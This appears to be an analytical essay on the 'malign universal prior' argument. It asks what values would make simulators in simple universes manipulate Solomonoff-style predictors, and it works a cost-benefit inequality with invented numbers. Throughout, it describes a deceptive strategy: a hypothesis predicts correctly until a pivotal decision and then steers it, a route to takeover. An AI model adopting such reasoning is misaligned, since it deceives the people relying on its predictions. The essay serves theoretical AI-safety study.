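# Which values would make it worthwhile to manipulate inductors in other universes

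## How the inhabitants of a hypothesis could have a motive to shape predictions

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where a stream of data comes from, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts what comes next by averaging over the programs that fit the data so far. The weighting is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that some short programs compute entire universes, and that intelligent life may arise in some of these. Such life could work out that its own behaviour affects the predictions that people elsewhere make with the universal prior. It could then act to change those predictions, and the decisions based on them, if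 its values made that worthwhile.

### Programs as hypotheses

Start with a string of bits x, for instance the readings of a sensor up to now. Fix a universal machine U, in effect a programming language that can express any computation, and write its programs in bits too, coded so that no program is the opening of another. The universal prior of x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summing over every program p whose output on U begins with x,

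where |p| is the length of p in bits. A program of 100 bits contributes 2^(−100), and one of 101 bits contributes half as much. Since 2^(−|p|) is also the chance that |p| tosses of a fair coin spell out p, one can read M(x) as the probability that a machine fed with random bits prints something that starts with x.

Predicting the next bit means conditioning on the data so far. If the data are 0101, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(01011) divided by the sum of M(01010) and M(01011). Conditioning removes every program whose output contradicts the data and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. So if one program is 20 bits longer than another, it has about a millionth of the other's weight for as long as both fit the data.

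If a program of L bits generates the data, M gives every stretch of that data a weight of at least 2^(−L), so the total surprise of the predictions, measured in bits, can never exceed L. This limits the total error, but the error can come at any time.

Nobody can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints. *Learning Universal Predictors* mentions two approximations: the Speed Prior, which also penalizes programs for running long, and an algorithm called Context Tree Weighting. An "inductor" is any system that predicts with the universal prior or an approximation to it.

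### Universes inside short programs

The formula penalizes programs only for their length, so a program can count as simple even if it runs for longer than any physical universe lasts. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a restatement of Christiano's argument, illustrates this with the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the surrounding room. Another could simulate the Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning, with instructions for finding the right keyboard. Those instructions take many bits, but the program for the whole universe may well be the shortest of the three, since the initial state of a universe can take fewer bits to describe than the state of a room. A fourth program could simulate a different universe, with simpler laws than ours, in which somebody has a reason to simulate us, and then copy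 out what the simulated person types.

Xu uses an analogy from programming to explain how such a detour could be the shortest route. Imagine a version of Python in which every character outside quotation marks has to be typed ten times. Programs written directly in this language would be very long, but Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest way to write nearly anything is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, then put a normal Python program in quotation marks. These programs would bypass any safety features the awkward language had. A simple universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes could play the same role as exec.

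Xu also estimates how many bytes such a universe would take, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. People who compete to write the shortest programs have written the rule in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu starts with the smallest figure and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for an instruction about which cell to read and how often, for a total of about 16 bytes. Xu thinks 10 to 1000 bytes is a reasonable range.

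The figure for the starting pattern has the weakest support. Xu cites a ten-cell pattern in the Game of Life that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern in a related game that copies itself. Growth and copying fall far short of intelligence, and nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to it. Still, even a large error in the estimate would do little harm to the argument, because the programs that matter are the ones that remain after conditioning on everything an inductor has observed by the time it informs an important decision. Xu guesses that those observations come to at least a million bytes, so even a thousand bytes for a universe with agents in it is small by comparison.

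Christiano and Xu call these agents consequentialists, meaning only that they act to bring about outcomes they prefer. The term does not imply that they accept the ethical theory of consequentialism.

### From life in a program to control of a prediction

To make predictions, a program that simulates a universe must also specify an output channel, the part of the simulated universe that it reads as its prediction. In the Game of Life, this could be a single cell that the program samples at a fixed interval. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. Anyone able to move iron to the Moon could determine what that program prints. The program is long, so it carries very little weight, but it shows how actions inside a universe can determine a program's output. This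 is true even if nobody runs the program, because its output is a mathematical fact that depends on what the inhabitants would do.

In Christiano's argument, life appears somewhere in a simple universe and, given enough time, spreads until it controls most of what happens there. The inhabitants complete their physics and find that their universe has a very short description in some models of computation. In the discussion beneath Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Christiano retells this as a story about our own descendants, who learn that their physics is a Turing machine (the standard abstract computer) with 22 internal states. They have simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior in terms of Turing machines. They therefore know that some inductors give their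 universe a lot of weight, and they can work out which of its simple features a program would be likely to read.

From here on they can act as simulators. From their own universe, the home universe, they model others and look for target universes, where somebody is about to make an important decision with an inductor. They compute the data which that inductor will have seen and write those data into the channels they can control. As long as what they write matches the real data, the programs that contain them survive the conditioning. When the decision arrives, they carry out the intervention, or manipulation, by writing something else. The inductor then predicts, say, that a certain policy will turn out well, its users adopt the policy, and the target universe goes the way the simulators wanted.

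A program that predicts correctly a million times and then deceives need not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly, because it doesn't need an extra instruction to switch. Its instructions are something like "run this cellular automaton and print the value of this cell every so many steps", and the change of behaviour comes from the reasoning of the people inside. The guarantee about total error offers little protection, because one confident falsehood at the right moment adds only a few bits to that total, and an agent with goals can wait for that moment as long as it likes.

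Cohen objects to an earlier step in the argument, claiming that the inhabitants cannot know their output channel. In Cohen's model, the universe exists on the work tapes of a Turing machine, which writes its predictions to a separate tape that it never reads. Nothing on that tape affects the universe, so nothing the inhabitants observe can reveal what the machine prints or when. With two work tapes, an input tape and ten internal states, there are 80 situations in which the machine could print 0, 1 or nothing, which gives 3^80 possible output rules, more than 10^38. For every rule that prints a 1 when some event occurs, there is an equally likely rule that prints a 0.

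Christiano answers that the inhabitants do not need to know. They write out all the data the inductor has already received, followed by the bit they want it to predict. Under a rule that swaps 0 and 1, the entire sequence comes out inverted, so it disagrees with the data at the first bit and the inductor rejects it. The inhabitants can use many channels at once, and it does not matter if most of them fail. Their influence depends on how the weight of the channels that succeed compares with the weight of programs that produce the same data without manipulation. Those programs also need an elaborate rule to find one particular camera on one particular planet.

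This seems to deal with the symmetry between 0 and 1, but it does not establish how the weights compare, and Cohen and Christiano continued to disagree widely about that. Cohen's first point estimates were 96 bits for the simulators and 30 bits for a program that picks out important decisions directly, without any inhabitants. Christiano found it hard to imagine a direct program that had no simpler counterpart for a civilization to exploit.

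There are other doubts about the argument that the universal prior is malign, the usual word for a prior that agents steer toward ends its user does not share. Nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) points out that simulators who are themselves inside a computation cannot simulate anyone using the true, uncomputable prior. They can only study approximations, and a practical approximation would favour fast programs over slow ones that compute whole universes. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Cole Wyeth, formerly a sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but still guesses that the prior is not malign "in practice". These disputes are separate from the question of why simulators would want to influence predictions if they had the channels and computing power to do so.

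### Where preferences come in

The argument up to the discovery of the channels concerns physics and computation, and a civilization could know all of it and do nothing. The next step, from "our behaviour affects the universal prior" to "we will control how it does", relies on a premise about the civilization's preferences.

Xu writes that the consequentialists might shape predictions "to gain access to more resources in other universes". Christiano's post devotes a section to this motive, "If we controlled the universal prior". Cohen's reply goes through the rest of the post almost paragraph by paragraph, but it summarizes that section in one sentence and records no disagreement. The long exchange that followed was mostly about channels and bit counts. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Christiano describes the simulators as searching "the universes we care about" for places where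 someone is using the prior, then weighting those places by "something like their importance to us". Both phrases assume that the simulators care about some universe other than their own.

The preferences that give the simulators a motive also account for much of their power. An honest program has to find its sensor among all the places in a universe where data could be read. The simulators can ignore every place where success would gain them nothing. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, because only there does the local version of the prior favour them enough, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight there by the same factors, a gain of some 30 to 40 bits. Simulators who did not care about other universes would have no such cases to concentrate on.

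Accounts differ on what the simulators might want. In the discussion under Cohen's reply, Christiano imagines a civilization that cares about human flourishing and sees a way to get more of it in another universe. In the story about our descendants, the motive arises when they come to suspect that they exist only in the imagination of someone thinking about Solomonoff induction, and that this someone lives in a more meaningful or important universe than theirs. Wyeth suggests that the simulators might care about all computable or mathematical universes, lists this among the argument's requirements, and suspects that such caring rests on a philosophical mistake.

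The same problem arises without the universal prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a truthful oracle that concludes it is probably in a simulation, because civilizations could easily run millions of copies of any pivotal moment, and answers accordingly. This argument hardly depends on programs or their lengths, but the oracle still has to work out what the simulators want, and the simulators still have to want something from universes they do not live in.

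Cohen's 96-bit estimate included 20 bits for the decision to shape predictions: 15 for choosing to imitate the data behind important decisions and 5 for choosing to deviate. Christiano took this to mean that only about one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior, which he thought was surprisingly low but not indefensible. Neither figure is based on an account of which values would lead to the decision. In the same exchange, Christiano called the quantitative dispute over channels a "blow-out" and said the main remaining uncertainty was "whether any sophisticated civilizations are motivated to do this kind of thing".

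A reader on the forum LessWrong had asked Christiano about this more bluntly. If these beings have enough computing power to simulate many universes like ours, and their own universe starts from simpler conditions, "what do they want our universe for?" No matter or energy passes from the target universe to theirs, and in Christiano's account they never learn whether the attempt worked. Xu imagines them breaking into the target universe by getting someone there to run a program that contains them, but the originals would stay where they were and keep spending resources on the effort. Their only possible gain is therefore a change in what happens in the target universe.

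## The condition a value system must meet for intervention to pay

Simulators who change a decision in another universe pay for it at home, at the very least in computing power. They have a reason to pay if the change is worth more to them than anything else they could have done with what they spent. The condition is

w × p × V > C

where

- w is the caring weight on the target universe, meaning how much the simulators count an outcome there compared with the same outcome at home, where the weight is 1;
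- p is the chance that the attempt changes the decision;
- V is the value of the change, counted as if it happened at home;
- C is the value that the simulators give up at home.

Physics and computation largely determine p and how much computing the attempt takes. If we treat both as given, we can ask how the simulators' values affect whether the attempt is worthwhile.

V is the difference between the target universe's future with the intervention and its future without it. If the people there would have used their resources almost as the simulators wish, V is small however rich their universe is. The simulators can also expect to gain less than V if they might push in the wrong direction. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist doubts that simulators could work out which prediction they should want, since they would have to forecast the distant future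 of somebody else's world. Suppose that a push in the wrong direction does as much harm as one in the right direction does good. Simulators who pick the right direction 60% of the time can then expect to gain 0.6V − 0.4V, or a fifth of V, while simulators who guess at random can expect to gain nothing.

C also measures the value simulators give up, not the matter they use. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu points out that simulators could use their computers for other things they care about, which might deter them. But Xu expects that controlling very small regions of space could give them most of the possible influence, and that they could avoid channels whose use would damage something they value. Most of C would then come from computing, and a universe with a great deal of computing power would give up only a small share of it. Xu also describes the computing as a "relatively fixed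 cost" that many targets could share. With several targets, the left side of the inequality becomes the sum of w × p × V over all of them, while C grows slowly. How slowly depends on whether the simulators need a precise history of each target, which Xu concedes could take a lot of resources.

Christiano's rule of weighting targets by their importance, which nostalgebraist quotes, is close to the left side of the inequality. Importance covers w and V, and Christiano multiplies it by the share of the prior that the simulators' universe and channel receive at the target, which largely corresponds to p. But the rule only divides effort among targets once the simulators have decided to make an effort. If they cared a thousand times less about every target, it would divide their effort the same way. Whether they should make any effort depends on C, so caring a thousand times less can change that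 decision.

### Four features of a value system

Two civilizations with the same physics, computers and chance of success can have different values, so that one satisfies the inequality and the other doesn't. We can split these values into four features: where they locate value, how they weight universes, how value grows with resources, and whether they restrict the means of pursuing it.

If values are tied to a particular place or person outside the target universe, nothing in that universe can count towards them, so w is zero and no prize is large enough to make intervention worthwhile. For example, someone who wants a particular forest to survive can get that only where the forest is, whereas someone who wants less suffering can get it wherever there are minds.

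An agent might give equal weight to every universe that counts, or more weight to those with simpler laws. The weight on a target can exceed 1, as it might for the descendants in Christiano's story, who suspect that another universe is more important than theirs.

How fast value grows with resources affects both sides of the inequality. An agent whose value is linear in resources considers a universe with twice the resources twice as good. Other agents get diminishing returns from resources, so a prize of a given size may be worth much less to them, but the resources they spend at home may be worth less too.

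Restrictions on means matter because the intervention is a deception. An agent that dislikes deceiving people can include that dislike in C, but an agent with a strict rule against deception won't intervene, however much larger the left side of the inequality is than the right.

These features can vary independently. A civilization might want happiness in every universe, count all universes equally, always want more of it, and still refuse to lie to get it.

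### An invented case

The numbers in this case are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has estimated the real values. An attempt uses 10^(−12) of the home universe's resources and has a 10^(−6) chance of changing the decision. If it succeeds, resources equal to those of the entire home universe go to the simulators' goals instead of to things they don't value.

Consider an agent whose value is linear in resources, who weights both universes equally and who has no objection to the means. Let the home universe's resources be worth 1. Then w = 1, V = 1 and C = 10^(−12), so the expected gain is

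1 × 10^(−6) × 1 = 10^(−6),

which exceeds the cost a million times. The attempt will almost certainly fail, but this agent cares about the average result and would pay up to a millionth of its universe for a single try.

The break-even weight, the smallest weight at which the attempt repays its cost, comes from setting the two sides equal:

w* = C / (p × V) = 10^(−12) / 10^(−6) = 10^(−6).

An agent with this weight would trade one happy life at home for a million equally happy lives in the target universe, but not for fewer. Most people would call that a very faint concern for the other universe, yet in the invented case any greater weight is enough to make intervention worthwhile.

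The break-even weight depends on the inputs. If the chance of success is 10^(−9), the weight rises to 10^(−3). At 10^(−12) it reaches 1, and an agent with any preference for its own universe should not intervene. Simulators who pick the right direction only 60% of the time need five times the original weight, or 5 × 10^(−6). Competition also raises the weight. Xu imagines a hundred civilizations with equal influence and different preferences taking turns at random, so that each can expect a hundredth of the resources. If each still spends the full amount, the break-even weight becomes 10^(−4). But if spending 10^(−12) once covers a thousand equally good targets, a weight of 10^(−9) on each is enough.

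In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth requires that the simulators care "very much" about influencing the mathematical multiverse. Given these figures, that looks too strong as a general requirement, because an agent that cares very little can still find an attempt worthwhile if it takes few resources. But Wyeth also requires a large amount of computing power and perhaps coordination with other would-be simulators. If those make the attempt demanding enough or its success unlikely enough, the simulators would have to care very much. How much they must care therefore depends on the resources the attempt takes and its chance of success, and the invented case assumes both numbers.

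### Why a general appetite for resources is not enough

Agents with very different goals tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources, because these help with nearly any goal. Writers on AI risk call this tendency instrumental convergence, and Xu uses it to argue that life will spread through a hospitable universe. Within one universe, the argument covers even agents with narrow concerns. A civilization that cares only about its own planet can still use distant stars, by bringing their energy home or building defences around them. If the same argument applied to the stars of other universes, we could skip the question of caring weights.

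Nothing can be brought back from a target universe, so a star there can serve a goal only if something that happens there can fulfil it. A civilization that cares only about its own planet therefore has no use for any number of stars in a target universe.

Wanting information doesn't give the simulators a reason to intervene either. They might be able to get the target's inhabitants to carry out useful calculations, then read the answers from their own model of the target, but their own computers would have to perform every step. Doing the calculations directly would take less computation. As nostalgebraist notes in a related argument about nested simulations, each level runs slowly because a simulated universe includes "irrelevant galaxies" along with the part one wants. And if the simulators are curious about what an altered target would discover, they can alter the simulation without changing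 the real target.

Xu describes how simulators who take over one universe could use its resources to influence the prior further and so take over more universes. Those resources would help them only to gain influence in other universes. If the simulators value nothing outside their home universe, every step in this chain is worthless to them.

Acausal trade, which Xu mentions, is harder to dismiss. In such a trade, parties that cannot communicate work out what the others would agree to and act on it. Simulators who care only about their own universe might act in a target universe for a third party that helped them at home in return. The third party would need some power over the simulators' home universe, but Christiano assumes that the simulators already control most of what happens there. It would therefore have little to offer, though a bargain would still be possible.

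Xu's explanation of the motive, that simulators want "access to more resources in other universes", therefore needs a further premise. Such access motivates only agents who want something that the resources could produce in those universes. Xu seems to assume such agents, writing from a simulator's point of view about wanting to "affect material consequences in other universes" and ignoring universes that cannot support life. The phrase is accurate for simulators with universe-spanning values, but their interest in the resources depends on those values and cannot replace them. The same applies to copies of themselves that simulators might get running in the target universe. A copy could use the resources there, but the originals have a reason to create it only if they care what happens to it.

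In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for instrumental convergence has a gap even within a single universe. Nick Bostrom's widely used statement of the thesis contains two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the first does not establish the second, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law.

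For agents with purely local goals, Goal Realization itself is false of resources in other universes, because having those resources would not make the agents more likely to succeed at home. It is true for agents whose goals can be fulfilled in the target universe, but Thorstad's gap remains, since these agents may have better uses for their computers or may object to deceiving strangers.

Thorstad's criticism has less force here than in its original setting. Thorstad was criticizing the argument that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, which relies on a claim about a wide range of agents. Xu describes the argument about the universal prior as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim". A single universe can be enough if it is simple and its inhabitants want to influence ours. Such a universe could exist even if agents have no general tendency to seek power. But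 without that tendency, anyone who makes the argument has to say which values the inhabitants hold.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but warns that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. This seems to apply to the simulators, who can keep a trillionth of their universe or use it for a small chance of directing another. The first option gives them more power if their goals concern only their own universe, but the second may if their goals span universes. Tarsney adds that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That describes a civilization spreading through its own universe much better than one with a one-in-a-million chance of controlling another.

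Xu is "relatively confident" in arguments from instrumental convergence but warns that speculation about the preferences of simulated agents is likely to lead to errors. That caution is reasonable when asking whether life will spread, but whether anyone would give up resources at home for an effect in another universe depends on their preferences.

### Whether the agent thinks it can make a difference

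An agent can care a great deal about a target universe and still do nothing because it believes its actions make no difference there. The inductor's prediction depends on how the simulators behave, but no signal passes between the inductor and the simulators. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of dependence gives an agent a reason to act.

Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its action would cause. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* observes that agents who follow it "do not try to acausally influence other agents", although others can influence them, for instance by simulating them and rewarding the simulated copies. On this view, causal decision theorists could be targets of the scheme but would not carry it out themselves. The commenter thinks the scheme could still go ahead if at least some of the life in the simulators'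 universe follows a different theory.

A causal decision theorist could also take part. If the simulators suspect that they exist inside a calculation an inductor is running, as the descendants in Christiano's story do, their behaviour may cause the prediction in the ordinary sense. They would then multiply the value of success by their credence that they are in that position.

Agents that follow other decision theories do not need this suspicion. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, including parts it cannot affect causally. This is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents choose far away. The blog post *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Caspar Oesterheld, who called it multiverse-wide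 superrationality. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were determining the output of a calculation wherever that calculation occurs. This closely fits the simulators' position, because the inductor's prediction depends on a calculation that includes them.

The inequality works with any of these theories if p is the agent's own estimate of how much more likely the decision is to go its way if it intervenes than if it doesn't. An agent that counts only causal effects and is certain it is not inside an inductor's calculation will set p to zero. It has no break-even weight, because no amount of concern for the other universe would make the attempt worthwhile.

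## Values that count what happens in other universes

For manipulation to be worthwhile, an agent that believes it can change a decision in another universe must also care about the outcome there. The easiest way to do so is to value something regardless of where it happens. A total utilitarian, for instance, judges outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. If "everyone" includes people in other universes, a happy life in the target universe counts as much as one in the agent's own, so w is 1, as it was for the agent in the invented case.

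The same is true of an agent that wants as many objects of some kind as possible, wherever they are. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld imagines a queen who cares only about making paperclips and a king who cares only about making staples. Each rules a separate universe and has a hundred tons of steel. Oesterheld points out that they can gain nothing by cooperating, since any steel one of them spends on the other's goal is no longer available for their own. But the queen has a strong reason to intervene in the king's universe, because she values a paperclip made from his steel as much as one made from hers. For a 1% chance of redirecting all of his steel, she would give up anything less than a ton of her own.

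Some values without a location clause work differently. Oesterheld also describes the Namuhs, a species that cares only about non-simulated Namuhs, whose bodies need slightly different laws of physics from ours. However much they cared about Namuhs in other universes, they could gain nothing by steering a decision in ours, because V would be zero. Oesterheld also imagines a civilization of brilliant mathematicians who value each interesting discovery once, wherever it is made. Steering a target towards mathematics would help them only if its inhabitants found something that the mathematicians would otherwise have missed.

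Oesterheld writes about cooperation between agents who cannot communicate. Two of the conditions for it also apply to intervention: the agents must care at least partly about consequences, and they must care about other parts of the multiverse. Lukas Finnveden, who has also written about this kind of cooperation, calls values that meet the second condition "universe-wide".

The first condition seems easy to meet, at least for humans. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 7.6% would not. The second condition is harder to meet. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and prefer local causes when they do give. So most people seem to be somewhat altruistic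 but to care less about distant events.

Universe-wide values may also cover less than the simulators' values would have to. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory with room for a great many agents, including a single infinite space. Someone could care about everybody in such a space and still be indifferent to universes outside it with different laws. The simulators and their targets may share no physics, and their only connection may be that some program computes each of them.

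Distance can change what people want as well as how much they want it. Oesterheld's example is that many people who favour legalizing cannabis would be uncomfortable if their spouse or daughter started smoking it regularly. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant things more abstractly, and in some experiments this led them to give more weight to moral considerations and less to local circumstances. Oesterheld thinks the theory probably applies to many other evolved species. If so, w is not really a single number, because simulators might care a good deal about suffering in a target universe but not at all about customs they would defend fiercely at home.

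### Why an infinite collection needs weights

Counting every universe equally works for any finite number of universes. But there are infinitely many programs, so an agent that counts every universe they compute has to add up infinitely many terms.

Suppose that infinitely many universes have a value of +2 each and infinitely many others have a value of −1. If we add them alternately, the total grows without limit. If we add three bad universes for every good one, it falls without limit. The universes are the same in both cases, and nothing about them determines which order to use. Even when the total is clearly infinite, adding one more happy planet leaves it infinite, so an agent that compares totals has no reason to prefer intervening to doing nothing.

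Adding up only the changes works if the simulators alter one decision in one universe, because the difference is finite. But an infinite collection of universes may contain infinitely many inductors in the same situation, and infinitely many civilizations that reason just as the simulators do. If all those civilizations make the same choice, intervening leads to infinitely many successes and infinitely many sacrifices. Oesterheld notes that correlated decisions can affect an infinite amount of value even when each agent has only a finite effect, and expects a solution to preserve most of the conclusions of finite ethics. That expectation doesn't help the simulators much, because w depends on which solution they adopt.

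They also cannot simply treat everyone alike. We can number the people in an infinite population 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world A, only persons 1, 5, 9 and so on are happy. In world B, only persons 1, 3, 5 and so on are happy. World B is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody, so it seems clearly better. But we can also pair each happy person in A with a happy person in B, and each unhappy person in A with an unhappy person in B, so that nobody is left over. Anyone who thinks it makes no difference who is happy must then call the two worlds equally good. We therefore have to give up either that principle or the principle that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, although both are very plausible.

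An agent that uses weights gives up the second principle. It assigns each universe a share of its concern, and the shares add up to 1. Infinitely many equal shares would add up to either zero or infinity, so an agent that cares about infinitely many universes in this way has to care about some of them more than others.

Weights on whole universes don't guarantee a finite sum if the universes can hold unlimited value. If each universe has half the weight of the one before it but twice the population, every universe adds the same amount and the sum is infinite. A single universe that lasts forever causes the same problem. So the agent also needs weights on places and times within each universe, or a limit on how much value a universe can contribute.

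### Weights that halve with every bit

One well-known proposal, UDASSA, takes its weights from the universal prior. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested it on a mailing list in the late 1990s to answer the question of which observer one should expect to be, but he has since rejected it.

The weight of a moment of experience depends on the length of a program that computes the universe in which the moment occurs, plus the length of the instructions for finding the moment there. If the program takes 200 bits and the instructions take 100, the weight is about 2^(−300). A moment in the same universe that needs longer instructions has less weight. Strictly, the weight is a sum over all programs that produce the experience, but the shortest ones contribute most of it. The calculation also assumes that the shortest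 program has separate parts for the universe and the location, which need not be true.

Some people think these weights measure how real things are. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the idea that every possible mathematical object exists. Since nobody can draw from an infinite set with equal chances, the post weights the draw by simplicity and concludes that simpler universes "exist more".

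The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant keeps the weights but drops the claim about existence. Matolcsi explains in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) that Garrabrant proposes caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, which leads to nearly the same decisions as Solomonoff induction. Garrabrant illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about creatures in a cellular automaton. One speaker hopes the creatures will survive even after hearing that nobody will ever run the simulation again. The speaker still hopes so, "but not nearly as much", after learning that the rules of their world take millions of bits to describe.

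Simulators who think that a complex universe barely exists and simulators who barely care about it have the same w, so the inequality is the same for both. But the reason for the weights affects how widely other civilizations would share them. If simplicity determined how much a universe exists, any civilization that discovered this would have a reason to use the same weights. If the weights are only preferences, the inhabitants of a simple universe may have quite different ones. Matolcsi thinks the weights are preferences and denies that there is any objective measure of how real a universe is.

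Weighting by simplicity has an ugly consequence as a moral view. If two people are in equal pain and one lives next to a landmark that makes her easier to find, her pain counts for more. A defender could point out that some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite population, but these weights are just as unequal when there are only two people and we could treat them equally.

For the simulators, the weights set a limit on how complex a target can be. If the target universe takes K more bits to describe than the home universe, then

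w = 2^(−K).

In the invented case the break-even weight is 10^(−6). Since 2^(−19) is slightly more than that and 2^(−20) is slightly less, a target can be at most 19 bits more complex than home. The variations on the case give different limits:

| Version of the invented case | Break-even weight | Most extra bits a target can have |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success is 10^(−9) | 10^(−3) | 9 |
| A hundred civilizations compete | 10^(−4) | 13 |
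| Original figures | 10^(−6) | 19 |
| One payment covers a thousand equally good targets | 10^(−9) | 29 |

Even the most generous of these limits is less than four bytes. If the home universe takes 16 bytes, as in Xu's estimate, and the target takes 100, the difference is 672 bits and w is about 10^(−202). No plausible saving on computers would make up for that. Simulators with these values would manipulate inductors only in universes almost as simple as their own, or simpler.

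On this weighting, a simpler home universe gives its inhabitants more control over an inductor's predictions but no more reason to use it. Suppose one home universe is 10 bits simpler than another. Simpler universes have more weight in the inductor's prior, so its inhabitants have about a thousand times as much influence on the inductor, and p is about a thousand times larger, at least while their share of the prior is small. But their target is also 10 bits further from home in complexity, so w is about a thousand times smaller, and the product w × p stays the same.

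This cancellation assumes that the simulators and the inductor measure length in the same programming language. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi notes that in some contrived language, the laws of physics together with Bigfoot standing in the next room would make a very short program. The usual reply is that changing the language changes lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence will eventually outweigh. This may be a good reply about predictions, but it doesn't work for caring weights, because observations don't correct preferences and a fixed difference of 20 bits is enough to decide whether the simulators intervene. Simulators who use a different language might even find the target simpler than their own universe.

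Another reply is that complex universes could matter to the simulators as a class, even though no single one does, because there can be so many of them. K extra bits can take 2^K values, so there can be up to 2^K universes that are K bits more complex than home. Each has 2^(−K) times the home universe's weight, so all 2^K together would count as much as home. The clearest case is universes that share a set of laws but differ in a constant with many digits. Most of these universes need a long description individually, but "these laws, with any value of the constant" is short.

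To benefit from this, the simulators have to reach many universes with one attempt. In the invented case they would have to reach a millionth of the class, which is about a million universes when K is 40 and about 10^196 when K is 672. They could hardly study that many one by one, but they might not have to, because the bits in an output channel don't specify which universe they are meant for. If inductors in many universes have received exactly the same data, the same bits can influence all of them at once. Universes that differ only in regions their inductors have never observed would form such a group.

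But real data contain noise. Each random bit in a sensor's readings splits the universes that agreed up to that point into two groups, and the simulators' string fits only one of them. After 20 such bits, the string fits only about a millionth of the original universes. The million bytes of observations that Xu expects an inductor to have surely include far more than 20 random bits. The simulators could write many different strings, but then they would again need a separate attempt for each group of universes. So the counting reply shows that concern for complex universes need not vanish, but not that acting on it would be worthwhile. The best targets for these simulators would be inductors with short or very regular data, in situations that recur across many universes.

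### Importance without a formula

The descendants in Christiano's story, by contrast, do not think their world is important just because its physics turns out to be a tiny Turing machine, since they regard Turing machines as a product of how computer science happens to develop. They suspect that the inductor's users live in a more important universe, but if so, the reasons are unrelated to program length.

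For these simulators, w can be greater than 1. If w is 1,000, meaning that they count the other universe a thousand times as much as their own, an attempt that uses the hypothetical amount of resources is worthwhile even when its chance of success is only slightly better than 10^(−15).

Influence and concern also no longer cancel out. A simpler home universe still gives its inhabitants more influence on the inductor, but it no longer makes the target matter less to them, so w × p rises as the home universe gets simpler. The inhabitants of the simplest universes would then have the most influence and the most reason to use it. If civilizations tend to weight universes like this, the argument that the prior is malign is much stronger than if they care in proportion to simplicity.

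An inductor is a good target for the descendants if its users happened to pick a programming language that suits the simulators' physics and live in a universe that the simulators find meaningful. These conditions are largely unrelated, so few inductors may meet both.

Weights based on how important a universe feels can still produce infinite sums, as any other weights can. The descendants would get one if they gave infinitely many universes a thousand times the weight of their own. Their concern therefore has to fall off somehow, and Christiano's story doesn't specify how fast. It may fall off quickly enough to exclude most universes with inductors in them, including ours.

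A related worry is that a universe small enough to be simple might lack the computing power to simulate ours. Christiano replied that this does not matter if inhabitants of very big universes pay attention to us and some of them also care about small universes. "Big" here refers to computing power, and a big universe can still have a short program.

If simulators value resources equally everywhere, whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how much they can gain compared with what they use, not on the size of their home universe. The inhabitants of a huge universe therefore don't need an unusual fondness for small ones, even though our resources would be tiny compared with theirs. Suppose the home universe is a trillion times larger than in the invented case, but the attempt uses the same amount of matter and the possible gain is the same size. As shares of the home universe, C and V are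 both a trillion times smaller, so the break-even weight is still 10^(−6).

Some inhabitants of big universes might instead count each universe as a single unit, whatever its size. They would value our universe's future as highly as their own universe's, so w × V would be 1, while C would be 10^(−24). With a one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected gain would be 10^18 times C. Such agents would find nearly any inductor worth targeting, however little its users controlled in absolute terms, as long as the users' universe was one the agents counted.

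### Care spread over many distributions

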